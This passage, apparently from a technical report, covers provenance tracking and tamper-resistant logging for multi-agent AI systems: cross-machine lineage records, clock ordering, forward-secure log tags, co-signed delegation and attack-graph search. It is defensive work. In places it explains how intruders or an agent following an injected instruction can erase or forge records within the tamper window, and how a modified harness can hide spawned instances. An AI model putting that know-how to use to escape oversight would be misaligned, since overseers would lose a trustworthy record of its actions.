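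Matching connections requires the time because machines reuse ports. By default, Linux chooses outgoing ports from a range of 28,232. A machine that opens 200 connections per second to one service, using each port in turn, goes through the range in 28,232 / 200 ≈ 141 seconds. Clocks on two machines rarely agree exactly, so the match has to allow for a small difference. In this example, allowing one second would be safe, but allowing five minutes could join the wrong connections.

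Containers complicate the match because the host often translates their addresses. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a program listens on port 4000 in its container, and the host forwards its own port 8000 to it. The connecting machine logs port 8000 and the container logs port 4000, so the nodes don't match. CLARION records each translation as the host makes it and stores both versions of the address.

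An independent team attacked machines running TRACE in five exercises over four years. Irshad and colleagues report that TRACE captured evidence of more than 80 percent of the attack stages, but their summaries of the exercises add up to 88 of 114 steps, or 77 percent. Most of the attacks targeted a single machine, so both figures are weak evidence of how well TRACE follows activity between machines. In one attack that did involve two hosts, the data did not include the connection between them, so there were no records of it to match. In another, the intruder used credentials stolen from one machine to enter a second, then connected to a third. TRACE recorded all four stages of that attack, but the only team analyzing the data detected none of them.

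Another approach, described in *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025), uses eBPF to add an identifier to one packet of a connection. A recorder on the receiving machine extracts the identifier and finds the processes at both ends. The connection still works normally if the receiving machine has no recorder, so the method is fairly safe to install one machine at a time.

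Neither method would link A2 to A3, because the shell command connected to the queue and the queue worker made a separate connection. Even if the two had connected directly, the match would identify only process 4120, not A2.

### Alastor and short-lived functions

A serverless function is a small program that a cloud provider runs on request, in a container that the provider creates and later discards, so an investigator may find very little evidence left. *serverless forensics* (2026) describes Denonia, a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency in Amazon's serverless service for months. By the time Cado Security investigated, Amazon had recycled the environment, and the remaining evidence was a script in the function's code, three web addresses and the time of the first run.

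Datta, Polinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Alastor*, rebuild the history of such functions as follows:

1. A recorder in each container traces the system calls of the function's processes.
2. A proxy records web requests to outside addresses, including encrypted ones, and the recorder uses port numbers to match each request to a process.
3. The recorder builds a small provenance graph in the container.
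4. A central service collects these graphs at regular intervals. A container that is about to stop sends whatever the service hasn't yet collected.
5. The service joins the graphs using request IDs from the gateway, the program that passes requests between functions. It keeps the graphs of finished containers and labels them "terminated".

The Alastor paper describes a test on Hello,Retail!, an example online shop with 13 functions, to which a weakness was deliberately added. Providers often keep a container ready for the next request, and the attack exploited this. One request downloaded a script into the container that checks credit cards. A second request reached the same container, ran the script and copied the card database.

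A commercial tracing tool, Epsagon, drew the same diagram for the attack as for a normal purchase. Its other data showed an unusually slow call but not why it was slow. Alastor's graph contained the download, the script and the connection to the database, and it linked the two requests through the file.

Agents could easily leave the same kind of link. If A3 wrote a note in its container and the queue worker then reused the container for another instance, the second instance might read the note. A record organized by container would treat the two instances as one, while a record that listed only what created each instance would omit the link through the note. The host recorder therefore needs to keep the file's history from one run to the next.

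Alastor slowed the shop's functions by 13.74 percent on average. The worst case was a text-analysis function, which took 2.454 seconds instead of 1.228 because it made many system calls. The team estimated that filtered and compressed logs for 30 million requests a month would take 6.57 gigabytes, less than it expected raw logs to take.

The whole test system ran on one machine, so the evaluation showed that request IDs can link containers but didn't test lost messages or disagreeing clocks between machines. The final upload in step 4 is also less reliable than the paper suggests. It is supposed to run even when the container receives SIGKILL, the signal that forces a process to stop. But according to *pid_namespaces(7)*, a container's first process can't catch that signal when it comes from outside the container, so a forced stop would lose everything since the last collection.

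Datta and colleagues argue that dependency explosion doesn't arise in their system because its functions run only briefly. In *ERINYES*, Xi, Wan and colleagues (2025) list it among the problems of existing serverless methods and propose tracing individual requests instead. Concern about dependency explosion seems justified for agents, since a hosted instance can run for hours and read hundreds of files.

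### Ordering events when clocks disagree

Timestamps from two machines can put an effect before its cause. Suppose the queue runs on the first machine and the second machine's clock is 40 seconds slow:

| Event | Clock | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2's command submits `j-881` | First machine | 10:02:44 | 10:02:44 |
| A3's harness receives `j-881` | Second machine | 10:03:10 | 10:02:30 |
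| A3's harness sends its final report | Second machine | 10:03:32 | 10:02:52 |
| The queue receives the report | First machine | 10:03:35 | 10:03:35 |

An investigator has only the last column, and sorting by it makes A3 start 14 seconds before A2 asked for it.

The job number links the submission of `j-881` to its receipt. A message can't arrive before someone sends it, so the submission came first, whatever the clocks showed. Sequence numbers give the order within each harness's log. Together, the job number and sequence numbers prove that A2's request came before A3's deletion, without comparing any times. Datta and colleagues likewise rely on the order of requests between functions instead of exact timestamps.

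Matched messages also put limits on the clock error. Let θ be the second clock's time minus the first's, and assume it stays constant for this minute. Subtracting θ converts a time on the second clock to the first, so

- the job gives 10:02:30 − θ ≥ 10:02:44, or θ ≤ −14 seconds;
- the report gives 10:02:52 − θ ≤ 10:03:35, or θ ≥ −43 seconds.

The second clock was therefore between 14 and 43 seconds slow. The range is wide because the job waited 26 seconds in the queue, and a quick exchange of messages would narrow it.

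Some events have no chain of messages between them. Suppose A1 counted the files in the same customer folder at 10:03:20 on the first clock, and the second machine logged the deletion at 10:02:45. On the first clock, the deletion happened between 10:02:59 and 10:03:28, so it could have come before or after the count. The record should leave the two events unordered unless it is clear from the count whether the file was still there.

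### Hosted sandboxes and other companies' agents

A company that rents sandboxes usually can't install a recorder on the provider's hosts, but it can run one inside the sandbox and ask the provider for the sandbox ID, the image ID, the start and stop times, and whether anyone had used the environment before. Providers could also let each customer record its own containers without recording other customers'. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* describes an extension of eBPF that could make this possible by attaching monitoring programs to individual namespaces.

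Poeng and Schumacher propose tracking attacks between clouds by matching traffic in the kernels of the container hosts. Their method suits a company that controls its hosts on every cloud. Separate companies are unlikely to give each other access to their host kernels, so their harnesses have to include lineage information with the work they exchange.

| Direction | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
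| Parent to child | The parent's instance identifier, or a random alias for it | Lets the parent's company find the creator |
| Parent to child | Request number and attempt number | Connects every later message to this request |
| Parent to child | Hash of the task text and any files | Fixes what the parent sent |
| Parent to child | An address for receipts | Gives the child somewhere to report after the parent has finished |
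| Child to parent | The child's own instance identifier | Gives the parent's company something specific to ask about |
| Child to parent | The request number, the attempt number and a hash of what arrived | Shows that both sides mean the same work |
| Child to parent | Sandbox, container and image identifiers, or a reference to them | Leads to the operating-system records |
| Child to parent | Start and end times, with the log's sequence numbers | Helps to place events in order |
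| Child to parent | Receipts from any instances it started, or a statement that it started none | Shows whether the chain continues |
| Child to parent | The outcome and the date when the records will be deleted | Tells investigators how long they have |

The child's harness should send one receipt before the first model call and another at the end. The harness, not the model, should fill in all the receipt fields. Receipts also need signatures, since otherwise anyone who learned the request number could forge a receipt.

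An alias is better than the real identifier when the companies don't fully trust each other. With a new alias for each request, the other company can't tell which requests came from the same instance.

Some services will accept the work and return nothing about lineage. The parent's harness should then write a boundary entry, with an identifier of its own:

```
boundary:    x-31
from:        i-e417
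request:     r-907
sent to:     Company B's document agent
sent at:     10:41:07
reply:       result received, no lineage
beyond here: unknown
```

Readers often mistake an instance whose children nobody could record for one that had no children, and the last line prevents this. Missing receipts also don't prove that the work never ran. The reply field should distinguish "no response", "refused" and "records deleted", because an investigator might try again after the first, seek a legal order after the second and give up after the third. If the result from Company B enters A2's context, the harness should list `x-31` as its source.

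### From A2's host to A3's container

A3 ran on the company's own machines, so the link can be complete. Say the shell command was PID 5310 on the first machine and the container's ID was `c-4d19`:

| Link | Record on one side | Record on the other side | Shared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 to its command | The harness logs `i-e417` starting PID 5310 | The host logs PID 5310 with parent 4120 | Boot `b1`, PID and inode number |
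| Command to job | The harness logs output containing `j-881` | The queue logs `j-881` with `i-e417` | `j-881` |
| Job to container | The queue worker logs sending `j-881` to `c-4d19` | The container software logs a new process in `c-4d19` | `c-4d19` |
| Container to process | The container software logs host PID 48213 | The host logs PID 48213 in that container's control group | Host PID and `c-4d19` |
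| Process to A3 | The host logs PID 48213 with inode number 9034 | The second harness logs PID 77 with inode number 9034 and `i-03da` | Boot `b2` and 9034 |
| A3 to the file | The second harness logs the tool call under `i-03da` | The host logs a deletion by PID 48213 | The process and the file |

The fifth row relies on the pidfd inode number, which is the same on the host and in the container. If the harness ran in gVisor or a virtual machine, the host would have no such number for it, and the recorder inside the sandbox would have to supply this row and the last one.

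A3's derivation event also provides a shorter route, because it contains both `j-881` and `i-03da`. An investigator should follow both routes. If the derivation event comes from a container other than `c-4d19`, the queue may have delivered the job twice, and the investigator must match the deletion to the right attempt before attributing it to A3.

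## Protecting the lineage record from tampering

Both routes to A3 depend on stored records, and anyone with root access (full administrative control) on a machine could change or delete the records there. Intruders often do this. *HARDLOG* cites a figure that analysts found signs of log tampering in 72 percent of the attacks they investigated. An agent with a shell could also damage a log, by mistake or because it followed an injected instruction.

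### What has to be honest

The trusted computing base of a lineage record is everything that must work honestly before anyone can rely on the record. It differs by capture layer:

| Capture layer | What must be honest |
|---|---|
| LSM hooks | The kernel and every module loaded into it, the program that stores the records, and the storage |
| System-call auditing | The same, plus whoever sets the audit rules |
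| eBPF probes | The kernel, the probes, the program that collects their output, the storage, and anyone with the privileges to replace a probe |
| Windows event tracing | The Windows kernel, the collecting program and the storage, plus the application itself for application events |
| Harness hooks | The harness, its settings and libraries, the hook script, the storage, and the kernel underneath |
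| Application traces | The application, the tracing library, the trace collector, and every service that passes on a trace ID |

Whoever controls the kernel can change the harness's memory and files, so the harness's own log is no safer than the machine it is on, unless the records leave that machine quickly.

### Linux Provenance Modules

*Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) describes Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), a recorder designed for machines under attack. Its trusted computing base includes the kernel, the recorder and the storage, but not applications.

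**Complete mediation** means the recorder observes every operation that can move information between processes, files and other objects the kernel controls. LPM adds more than 170 hooks to the kernel, each directly after one of the LSM security hooks. If LPM can't record an operation, the kernel blocks it. An attacker who overloads the recorder can therefore halt the machine but can't run unrecorded operations on it.

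Bates and colleagues argue that LPM inherits the security hooks' coverage, which other researchers had formally verified. That claim now looks too strong, because the CamFlow team has pointed out gaps in the hooks.

**Isolation** protects the recorder, which runs outside the kernel. A 135-line SELinux policy stops other programs from interfering with the recorder or its storage. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip, holds hashes of the software that started the machine and can sign them so that another computer can check which kernel is running. However, any module loaded into the kernel can change any kernel memory, including LPM's, so LPM has to trust every loaded module.

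**Authenticated transfer** covers records that depend on network traffic. LPM attaches a digital signature to each outgoing packet. Only the holder of a private key can make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The receiving kernel checks the signature before passing the packet to any application, and drops the packet if the check fails. A valid signature shows which machine sent the packet, but not which process or agent instance.

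Like CamFlow, LPM accepts reports from applications. The kernel hashes an application's program file when the application starts, and LPM's recorder checks that hash against a known good value before accepting a report. The check doesn't help if someone takes over the application after it starts. For a harness written in JavaScript, it may also cover the wrong file, because the running program is usually the JavaScript runtime rather than the harness's own code.

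### The tamper window

A tamper-proof log prevents an intruder from changing or removing a record once it is stored, while a tamper-evident log only lets an auditor detect that this has happened. Detection is less useful to an investigator. Mishra and Sekar point out in *Sealing the Window* that without the missing records, analysts have to assume the worst about everything on the machine.

Either kind can fail if a record spends time in memory before it is protected, an interval called the tamper window. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, found that an event in Linux's audit system waits 25 to 250 milliseconds in a kernel buffer. An intruder who gains root access in that time can remove the records of the break-in before they reach the log. A2's 40-millisecond shell command could start and finish within the window.

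Sekar and colleagues measured the window in records during the eAudit study. They stopped a benchmark at a random moment, noted the length of the log, and waited for the recorder to finish writing. Everything it added after that moment must have been in memory. These are averages over 10 runs:

| Recorder | File benchmark | Script that repeatedly starts a program |
|---|---|---|
| auditd | 79,067 records | 87,963 records |
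| CamFlow | About 435,000 | About 280,000 |
| Sysdig | 51,955 | 70,164 |

This amounts to roughly a second, which is far too long. Mishra and Sekar timed working exploits for recent Linux vulnerabilities, and the three fastest gained root access and stopped the logger in 8 to 15 milliseconds.

Sekar and colleagues reported that eAudit shrinks the tampering window by a factor of about 100, but Mishra and Sekar later found that this holds only on a busy machine. Only the core that fills an eAudit cache checks whether the cache is due to be emptied, so when that core goes idle, its last records can stay in the cache. On a lightly loaded machine, the average window was close to 10 seconds, and in a few cases it approached 100 seconds.

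WinSeal lets active cores empty the caches of idle ones and sends records straight to a remote server that accepts additions but no changes. This shortens the window in which an attacker could alter records before they reach the server to between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, at a total overhead of 9.5 percent. WinSeal runs on standard Linux and ordinary hardware, but the window stays short only while the network connection is steady, and a one-minute outage extends it to a minute.

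### Keys that disappear after use

A logger can make records tamper-evident without a network by tagging each one with a message authentication code (MAC), which can only be computed with a secret key. If the key stayed the same, an intruder with root access could take it from memory and tag a false history. Forward-secure logging avoids this by changing the key after every record.

Let *M*ᵢ be the *i*th record and *K*ᵢ the key for it. The logger does three things:

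1. It computes the tag *T*ᵢ = MAC(*K*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ).
2. It derives the next key, *K*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ).
3. It erases *K*ᵢ.

*H* is a one-way function, so *K*₅ is easy to compute from *K*₄, but there is no practical way to get *K*₄ from *K*₅. The auditor keeps *K*₁ on another machine and can use it to recompute every later key and tag.

Suppose a harness writes four records, three for spawns and one for a deletion:

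| Record | Content | Tag | Key left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M*₁ | D0 spawns D1 | MAC(*K*₁, *M*₁) | *K*₂ |
| *M*₂ | D0 spawns D2 | MAC(*K*₂, *M*₂) | *K*₃ |
| *M*₃ | D0 spawns D3 | MAC(*K*₃, *M*₃) | *K*₄ |
| *M*₄ | D2 deletes a customer file | MAC(*K*₄, *M*₄) | *K*₅ |

An intruder then gains root access, finds *K*₅ and removes *M*₂ to hide where D2 came from. The auditor finds *M*₃ in second place and computes MAC(*K*₂, *M*₃), which doesn't match the stored tag because the logger made that tag with *K*₃. To repair the log, the intruder would have to retag *M*₃ with *K*₂ and *M*₄ with *K*₃, but both keys are gone. Changing "D2" to "D1" in *M*₄ also fails, because the new text needs a tag made with *K*₄, which is also gone.

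This protection depends on erasing old keys, but a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program) may remove an instruction that overwrites a key because the program never reads that memory again. In *Faster Yet Safer*, Hoang, Wu and Yuan avoid this by writing each new key over the old one. The program has to read the new key later, so the compiler can't remove the write.

The key also has to change with every record. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a deployed system that seals log entries at regular intervals. Paccagnella and colleagues pointed out that with one key per interval, an intruder who arrives partway through can take the current key and rewrite everything since the interval began. The intruder could use this to hide the spawning of an agent instance.

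### Cutting off the end

If the intruder removes *M*₄ instead, the three remaining records pass every check. The auditor sees a valid log of three spawns and no sign that a deletion followed.

The intruder can't continue this log convincingly, because the next record would need *K*₄ and only *K*₅ is left. Paccagnella and colleagues' remedy relies on this. An administrator asks the machine to log a known message just before each audit. Here the machine tags the message with *K*₅, but an auditor who has received only three earlier records expects *K*₄, so the check fails.

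Hoang and colleagues' second design, QuickLog2, keeps one combined tag for the whole log and doesn't store the separate ones. After each record, the logger updates it:

*T* ← *T* ⊕ *T*ᵢ

Here ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, so adding the same value twice cancels it out. After four records, *T* = *T*₁ ⊕ *T*₂ ⊕ *T*₃ ⊕ *T*₄. To make the log end at *M*₃, an intruder would have to replace *T* with the value *T* ⊕ *T*₄. The intruder can't compute this value, because the logger never stored *T*₄ and has erased *K*₄. The method works only with a new key for each record. If several records shared a key, the intruder could swap their order without changing *T*.

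A single tag has the drawback that one altered record makes the whole log fail, and the auditor can't tell which record it was.

Accidental faults can also look like tampering. If an overloaded logger drops one record, the auditor's keys no longer match the records that follow, and every later record fails verification. WinSeal avoids this by choosing each key according to the record's sequence number, so the auditor can skip the gap and check the rest. The administrator then decides whether to treat the gap as an attack. Ahmad and colleagues note that a crash can also cause a false alarm by destroying tags or records still in memory.

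### KennyLoggings, HardLog and Nitro

Paccagnella and colleagues' KennyLoggings was the first system to put forward-secure tags inside the kernel. It spends about 340 nanoseconds tagging each event before the event enters the buffer. To save time, it computes 200,000 keys in advance and makes more when half have been used. Those keys take up 3.2 megabytes of kernel memory, which is a lot of data to keep secret.

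Paccagnella and colleagues reported 8 to 11 percent overhead on programs that generate many events. Mishra and Sekar measured overheads in this range for KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 only at the lower event rates used in the original papers. At higher rates, the two systems slowed programs by a factor of 6 to 10 on average with one core in use, and by more with several, because the cores had to take turns computing tags. This might noticeably slow an agent that compiles a large program, but perhaps not one that mostly waits for a model to respond.

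HardLog, by Ahmad and colleagues, makes the log tamper-proof with a separate device. The prototype, a small computer board connected by USB, accepts new records from the machine but changes or deletes old ones only if an administrator authenticates. Its USB 3.0 connection handled about 12,000 small blocks per second one at a time and 489,000 in batches, so sending every record separately would be too slow.

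HardLog therefore divides events into two groups. Starting a program or changing permissions is critical, and the kernel allows such an event only once the device has every record so far. Other records reach the device within 15 milliseconds. The average slowdown was 6.3 percent.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the 15-millisecond bound when the best-known attack on logs needed hundreds of milliseconds. The bound has no such margin against the exploits that Mishra and Sekar timed. The rule for critical events now matters more than the bound, because most attacks have to start a program at some point.

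Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, returned to tags with Nitro, which runs entirely in eBPF. Each core has its own key and tag, so the cores don't wait for one another. On a machine with 36 logical cores, the secrets take up only 1.2 kilobytes. Nitro keeps a combined tag, as QuickLog2 does, but saves an encrypted copy from time to time so an auditor can narrow down where tampering happened. Without the encryption, an intruder could restore an old tag and delete every log entry made after it.

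Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on realistic programs. It lost almost no records, while the earlier systems lost 31 to 98 percent under the same conditions.

| | KennyLoggings | HardLog | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of protection | Tamper-evident | Tamper-proof | Tamper-evident |
| When it begins | When the kernel creates the record | Before a critical event, or within 15 ms for others | When the kernel creates the record |
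| What an investigator has after tampering | Proof of it, but perhaps not the missing records | The records that reached the device | Proof of it, and roughly where it happened |
| What it needs | A modified kernel | A modified kernel and the device | A kernel that supports eBPF |
| What it assumes | Tagging finishes before the intruder has root access | The intruder can't compromise the device | Tagging finishes before the intruder has root access |

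Zhao and colleagues explicitly state the assumption in the last row. It seems reasonable, because Hoang and colleagues found that three earlier systems took between 205 and 366 nanoseconds to tag a 256-byte record, and the fastest exploit that Mishra and Sekar timed took more than 20,000 times as long. But the assumption holds only if the machine was clean when logging began. If the intruder already has root access, new records can be false from the start.

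### Where to keep an agent's keys

Process 4120 probably runs its instances' shell commands under its own user account. If that account could read the file holding the signing key, a command from A2 might be able to copy the key. Keeping the key in the harness's memory is only a little better, because a fault in the harness could expose it.

The key should therefore belong to a separate signing service that runs under another account or, preferably, on another machine. The harness sends each record to the service, which numbers it, tags it, replaces the key, saves the record to append-only storage, and replies. Only the harness should be able to reach the service, and the model should have no tool that can reach it.

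Harnesses can also apply HardLog's rule for critical events. The harness waits for the service's reply before a spawn, a fork or a command that could delete something. The wait barely slows the agent, as with saving records to disk. The record of the request is out of reach before the action starts, so these events have almost no tamper window.

An intruder who takes over the harness can send the service false records from then on, but can't change earlier ones. The service can refuse some false records, such as a derivation event that reuses an identifier already registered for another child.

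*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for agents from different organizations, in which a private key protected by the kernel signs a chain of hashes of each agent's actions. So far it is a design without performance measurements. Protecting the key in the kernel would stop an agent from copying it, but not necessarily from getting the kernel to sign something false.

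### Having the parent co-sign

Tags work well inside one company, but they are poor evidence for anyone else. The auditor needs the starting key to check them, and anyone with that key could also have made them. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the auditor needs only the public key to check them.

A signature from the child's side alone doesn't prove who its parent was. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) shows this for systems in which different organizations, called deployers, run agents for one another. In a common design, each child's record includes a hash of its parent's record, and the child's deployer signs the child's record. Anyone who steals that deployer's key can hash another organization's record and sign a new record that lists it as the parent. The new record passes every check, although the supposed parent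 never agreed to it.

Their remedy is for both sides to sign the link. Let *v*_A be the parent's record and *v*_B the child's, without its signatures. Both deployers sign

τ = (*label*, *hash*(*v*_A), *v*_B),

which gives the pair Sig_A(τ) and Sig_B(τ). The label stops anyone from reusing the signatures in a different protocol. A thief with only B's key can produce the second signature but not the first, so the auditor rejects the false link.

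In a live test, an agent delegated a task to a second agent, which called a tool and wrote an answer with a local model. All 30 co-signed tasks passed verification, and the software rejected a link made with the child's key alone. Co-signed tasks averaged 813.1 milliseconds, compared with 770.8 without any signatures. Tasks with only the child's signature averaged 826.2, so most of the difference between the designs is probably noise. On three Amazon servers, making a co-signed record took an average of 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0. These times exclude connection encryption and any separate key-management service.

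Three details need changing for a lineage record like A3's.

The first is the choice of signers. When parent and child belong to the same deployer, Liu and Yu require only one signature, so anyone who steals that key can rewrite the chain. Both machines in the deletion case belong to one company, so the design as it stands would add no protection there. The company should give each machine's signing service its own key and treat the two machines as separate deployers.

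The timing of the signatures is also a problem. In the live test, the parent signed after the child had finished, because the child's record contains a hash of its output. If the child crashed halfway, there would be no co-signed link between them. The two services should instead sign the derivation event before the child's first model call, and sign the output separately.

Finally, the parent's side must be available to sign, or the delegation fails. A2 finished before A3 started, but A2 never held a key, so only the signing service on the first machine needs to be still running. The service can look up `j-881`, confirm that A2's logged tool call produced that job number, and sign.

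The link for A3 would then contain:

| Field | Value | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | `i-e417` and a hash of its derivation event | First machine |
| Request | `j-881` | Both |
| Child | `i-03da` | Second machine |
| Task text | Hash of what A3 received | Both, if the first machine kept the text it sent |
| Signatures | One from each machine's signing service | |

If an intruder stole the second machine's key and tried to attach A3 to the unrelated instance B1, the link would also need a signature from the service that logs B1's actions. That service would find no matching request and refuse to sign. An intruder with both keys could still forge the link.

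### False records and missing ones

A valid signature shows that a key holder signed a particular text and that nobody has changed it since, but the text may still be false. If a fault in the harness confused A1 with A2, the signing service would preserve the false record that A1 requested the shell command. Liu and Yu state that their signatures do not show whether an output was safe, and that their design relies on an honest runtime to report what the agent produced.

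Signatures are also poor evidence that a record is complete. The sequence numbers and combined tags reveal if someone removes a record after the logger has tagged it. Liu and Yu add a signed depth to each record, so an auditor will notice if someone presents a chain of four with one link missing. None of these methods detects an event that the harness never reported. If a modified harness starts a fourth instance in process 4120 without reporting it to the signing service, the sequence numbers still have no gap, every tag is correct, and the chain from A0 to A3 has the right depth.

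Complete mediation protects against omissions, but LPM can provide it only for operations that go through kernel hooks. Starting an agent instance inside an existing process doesn't go through them, so the instance can be missing from the record. It would still have to call a model, and if that model runs on a provider's servers, the provider's request log may be the only independent evidence that the instance existed.

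## Tracing an action back without implicating everything

An investigator with a complete and accurate record still has to search it. On a busy machine, a careless search will connect the deleted customer file to almost everything that ran that day.

### Backward and forward search

BackTracker, a Linux tool from 2003, established the usual method. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (King, Mao and colleagues) explains how it works and extends it to several machines. The investigator picks a starting point, such as a suspicious process or a changed file. BackTracker then searches its log of system calls backward in time and collects everything that could have affected the starting point.

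Each item in the resulting graph has a time limit, because nothing a program reads later can affect what it has already written. Write θ(*v*) for the limit of item *v*. An event at time *t* in which *u* affects *v* joins the graph if *v* is already there and

*t* ≤ θ(*v*).

If *u* is new to the graph, it joins with the limit θ(*u*) = *t*. Here is a short log:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A browser loads a page from site S1 |
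| 2 | The browser saves a file called `tool` |
| 3 | The browser loads a page from site S2 |
| 4 | A shell starts `tool` as a new process |
| 5 | The new process overwrites `report.doc` |
| 6 | A backup program copies `report.doc` |

A backward search from `report.doc` at time 5 collects the process that overwrote the file, along with the shell, `tool`, the browser and S1. The search follows the browser's events only up to time 2, so it leaves out S2, which the browser contacted only after saving `tool`.

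Forward search reads the same log in the other direction and collects everything the starting point could have affected. From S1, it reaches the browser, `tool`, the new process, `report.doc` and the backup. Investigators use it to find the extent of the damage. In an example from King and colleagues, an intruder replaces the program that lists files with one that also sends out private data, and a forward search shows whose files leaked.

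The team tested backward and forward tracing with a modified version of the Slapper worm on four web servers, only one of which was reachable from the internet. The 20-minute test produced about 1.6 million events, most of them from ordinary web traffic. The search started from a suspicious process on an internal server, went back to the exposed server, and then went forward to the other two infected machines.

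To keep the graph small, the backward search followed only one network message per machine. It found the earliest process in the graph that had received any messages and followed the latest message that process received. King and colleagues say this works well for simple worms, which usually take over a program and start a new process immediately. If the attacker waited, the search could easily pick the wrong message.

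BackTracker also ignores some files by default. For example, the login program reads and writes a list of current sessions, which makes every login appear to depend on all earlier ones. Ignoring the list removes a lot of clutter, but any such rule can also hide a real link.

### BEEP and the phishing email

Time limits don't help much with a program that runs all day. A backward search that reaches a browser collects every page the browser had loaded by then, which is the dependency explosion already seen in PASS.

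*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) gives a good example. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. The user clicked a link in one email to a malicious page, and the browser downloaded a program that opened a back door. A backward search of the ordinary audit log produced a graph with 354 edges. The graph included 225 browser connections and all the emails, though only one email and one website were part of the attack.

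Timing didn't identify the malicious website, because Firefox queues file writes for another thread to handle, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit and the write. The connection closest in time to the write was to Google. An earlier method, which splits a process at each network read, cut the graph to 145 edges but lost the link to the phishing email.

BEEP, a system by Lee and colleagues, divides a long-running process into execution units, usually one for each pass through its main loop. TRACE later did the same. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running Linux programs, 51 servers and 43 programs with user interfaces, and found that all of them handle events in such loops.

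BEEP works on finished programs, without their source code:

1. It runs the program on a few typical inputs and looks for loops near the top level that receive input or produce output. Firefox has 25,564 loops, and nine of them mark units.
2. It finds memory that one unit uses to pass work to another, such as an entry in a request queue. It ignores memory that many units share, such as a log buffer, because this would link nearly all the units together.
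3. It modifies the program to make an extra system call at the start of each unit and at each handover, so that the audit log contains both.
4. A backward search can then follow individual units instead of whole processes.

In the phishing case, BEEP cut the graph from 354 edges to 23 and kept the right email and website. For 100 randomly chosen files from a day of ordinary use, it cut the average number of edges from 786 to 67. The extra logging slowed programs by less than 1.4 percent.

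BEEP's biggest reduction, from 348 processes in the ordinary graph to 4, came in a forward search. An intruder had edited `.bash_history`, where a shell saves past commands. Every new shell reads this file when it starts, so the ordinary graph marked every later shell and everything it ran as contaminated.

This was correct for the staged attack, but the method can miss real causes. If the intruder had planted a command in the shell history and the user had later recalled and run it, the history would have been a cause of the attack. BEEP would probably have missed that link because it found no memory handovers worth logging in the shell. An agent's context is similar to a shell history, except that the model receives all of it on every turn.

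### MORSE and fading suspicion

BEEP requires a modified copy of every long-running program, and software vendors don't supply these copies. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, 2020) presents MORSE, which uses ordinary audit logs instead. MORSE gives each process and file a score from 0 to 1 for how trustworthy its data is, and treats anything below 0.5 as suspicious. Data from the internet starts with a low score, and files already on the machine start with a high one.

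Let *s* be a process's score and *x* a file's. When the process reads the file, its score becomes the lower of the two:

*s* ← min(*s*, *x*).

MORSE uses two rules to stop suspicion from spreading everywhere. They apply fully only to benign processes, meaning those that have not loaded suspicious code and were not started by a process that had.

**Attenuation** weakens suspicion each time a benign process writes a file:

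*x* ← min(*s* + 0.2, *x*).

Suppose a process reads a file with a score of 0 and writes a new file, then a second process reads that file and writes another, and so on. The new files score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the third is no longer suspicious. Hossain and colleagues argue that an attacker would need a working exploit for each program in the chain, which is very unlikely.

**Decay** raises a benign process's score over time, on the assumption that malicious input takes over a program quickly or not at all. If the score is *s*₀ just after a read, then *t* seconds later it is

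*s*(*t*) = 0.75 − (0.75 − *s*₀) · 2^(−*t*/0.25).

The gap between a process's score and 0.75 halves every quarter of a second, so a process that reads completely untrusted data, with a score of 0, is back above 0.5 after about 0.4 seconds.

A suspicious process gets neither benefit, so an attacker's own program can't clear itself by waiting.

The team tested MORSE on ten attacks by an independent group working for DARPA, the US defense research agency. MORSE's graphs were 35 times smaller on average than those from a plain forward search, and they left out nothing relevant. The average is a geometric mean, and individual results varied widely:

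| Attack | Nodes with a plain forward search | Nodes with MORSE |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious browser extension | 13,100 | 24 |
| Ransomware posing as a cleanup program | 3,100 | 39 |
| Tampered remote-login server | 59,967 | 1,988 |
| Firefox exploit running in memory | 11 | 11 |

The login server's graph stayed large because the server kept running and any of its later actions could have been malicious. A graph made within ten minutes of the attack would have had only 20 nodes. Agents that run for hours could produce large graphs for the same reason, which is a good reason to investigate early.

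### Why a model turn is a poor execution unit

A turn, or one pass through the agent loop, resembles an execution unit, and the harness can log where each turn begins without BEEP's analysis. But every turn can use the whole earlier context, whereas an ordinary unit mostly handles its own input.

Suppose an agent runs for 200 turns, and each turn adds one input and then takes one action. Action 1 can depend on one input, action 2 on two, and action 200 on all 200. The number of possible dependencies is

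1 + 2 + … + 200 = 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100.

If the turns were independent, there would be 200. Forks add to the problem because a child forked at turn 100 starts with 100 inputs, so its first action already has 101 possible sources.

| Arrangement | Possible dependencies |
|---|---|
| 200 independent turns | 200 |
| 200 turns in one context | 20,100 |
| A child that runs 100 turns after a fork at turn 100 | 15,050 |
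| A child that runs 100 turns after a spawn | 5,050 |
| Ten spawned instances with 20 turns each | 2,100 |

The last three rows count only the actions of the instances they list, and leave out the task text that each spawned instance receives.

BEEP's own rules could instead leave out real dependencies. Every turn uses the harness's stored list of messages, so BEEP would probably treat that list like a log buffer and ignore it. The graph would then show 200 separate turns, with no link between an instruction read on turn 3 and a deletion on turn 180.

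If compaction replaces the first 100 inputs with a summary, any of them may have influenced the summary, so all of them remain possible sources of a later action. Compaction still leaves an investigator less to read, because those inputs can affect later turns only through the summary, unless the agent reads one of them again.

### When bad input stays in context

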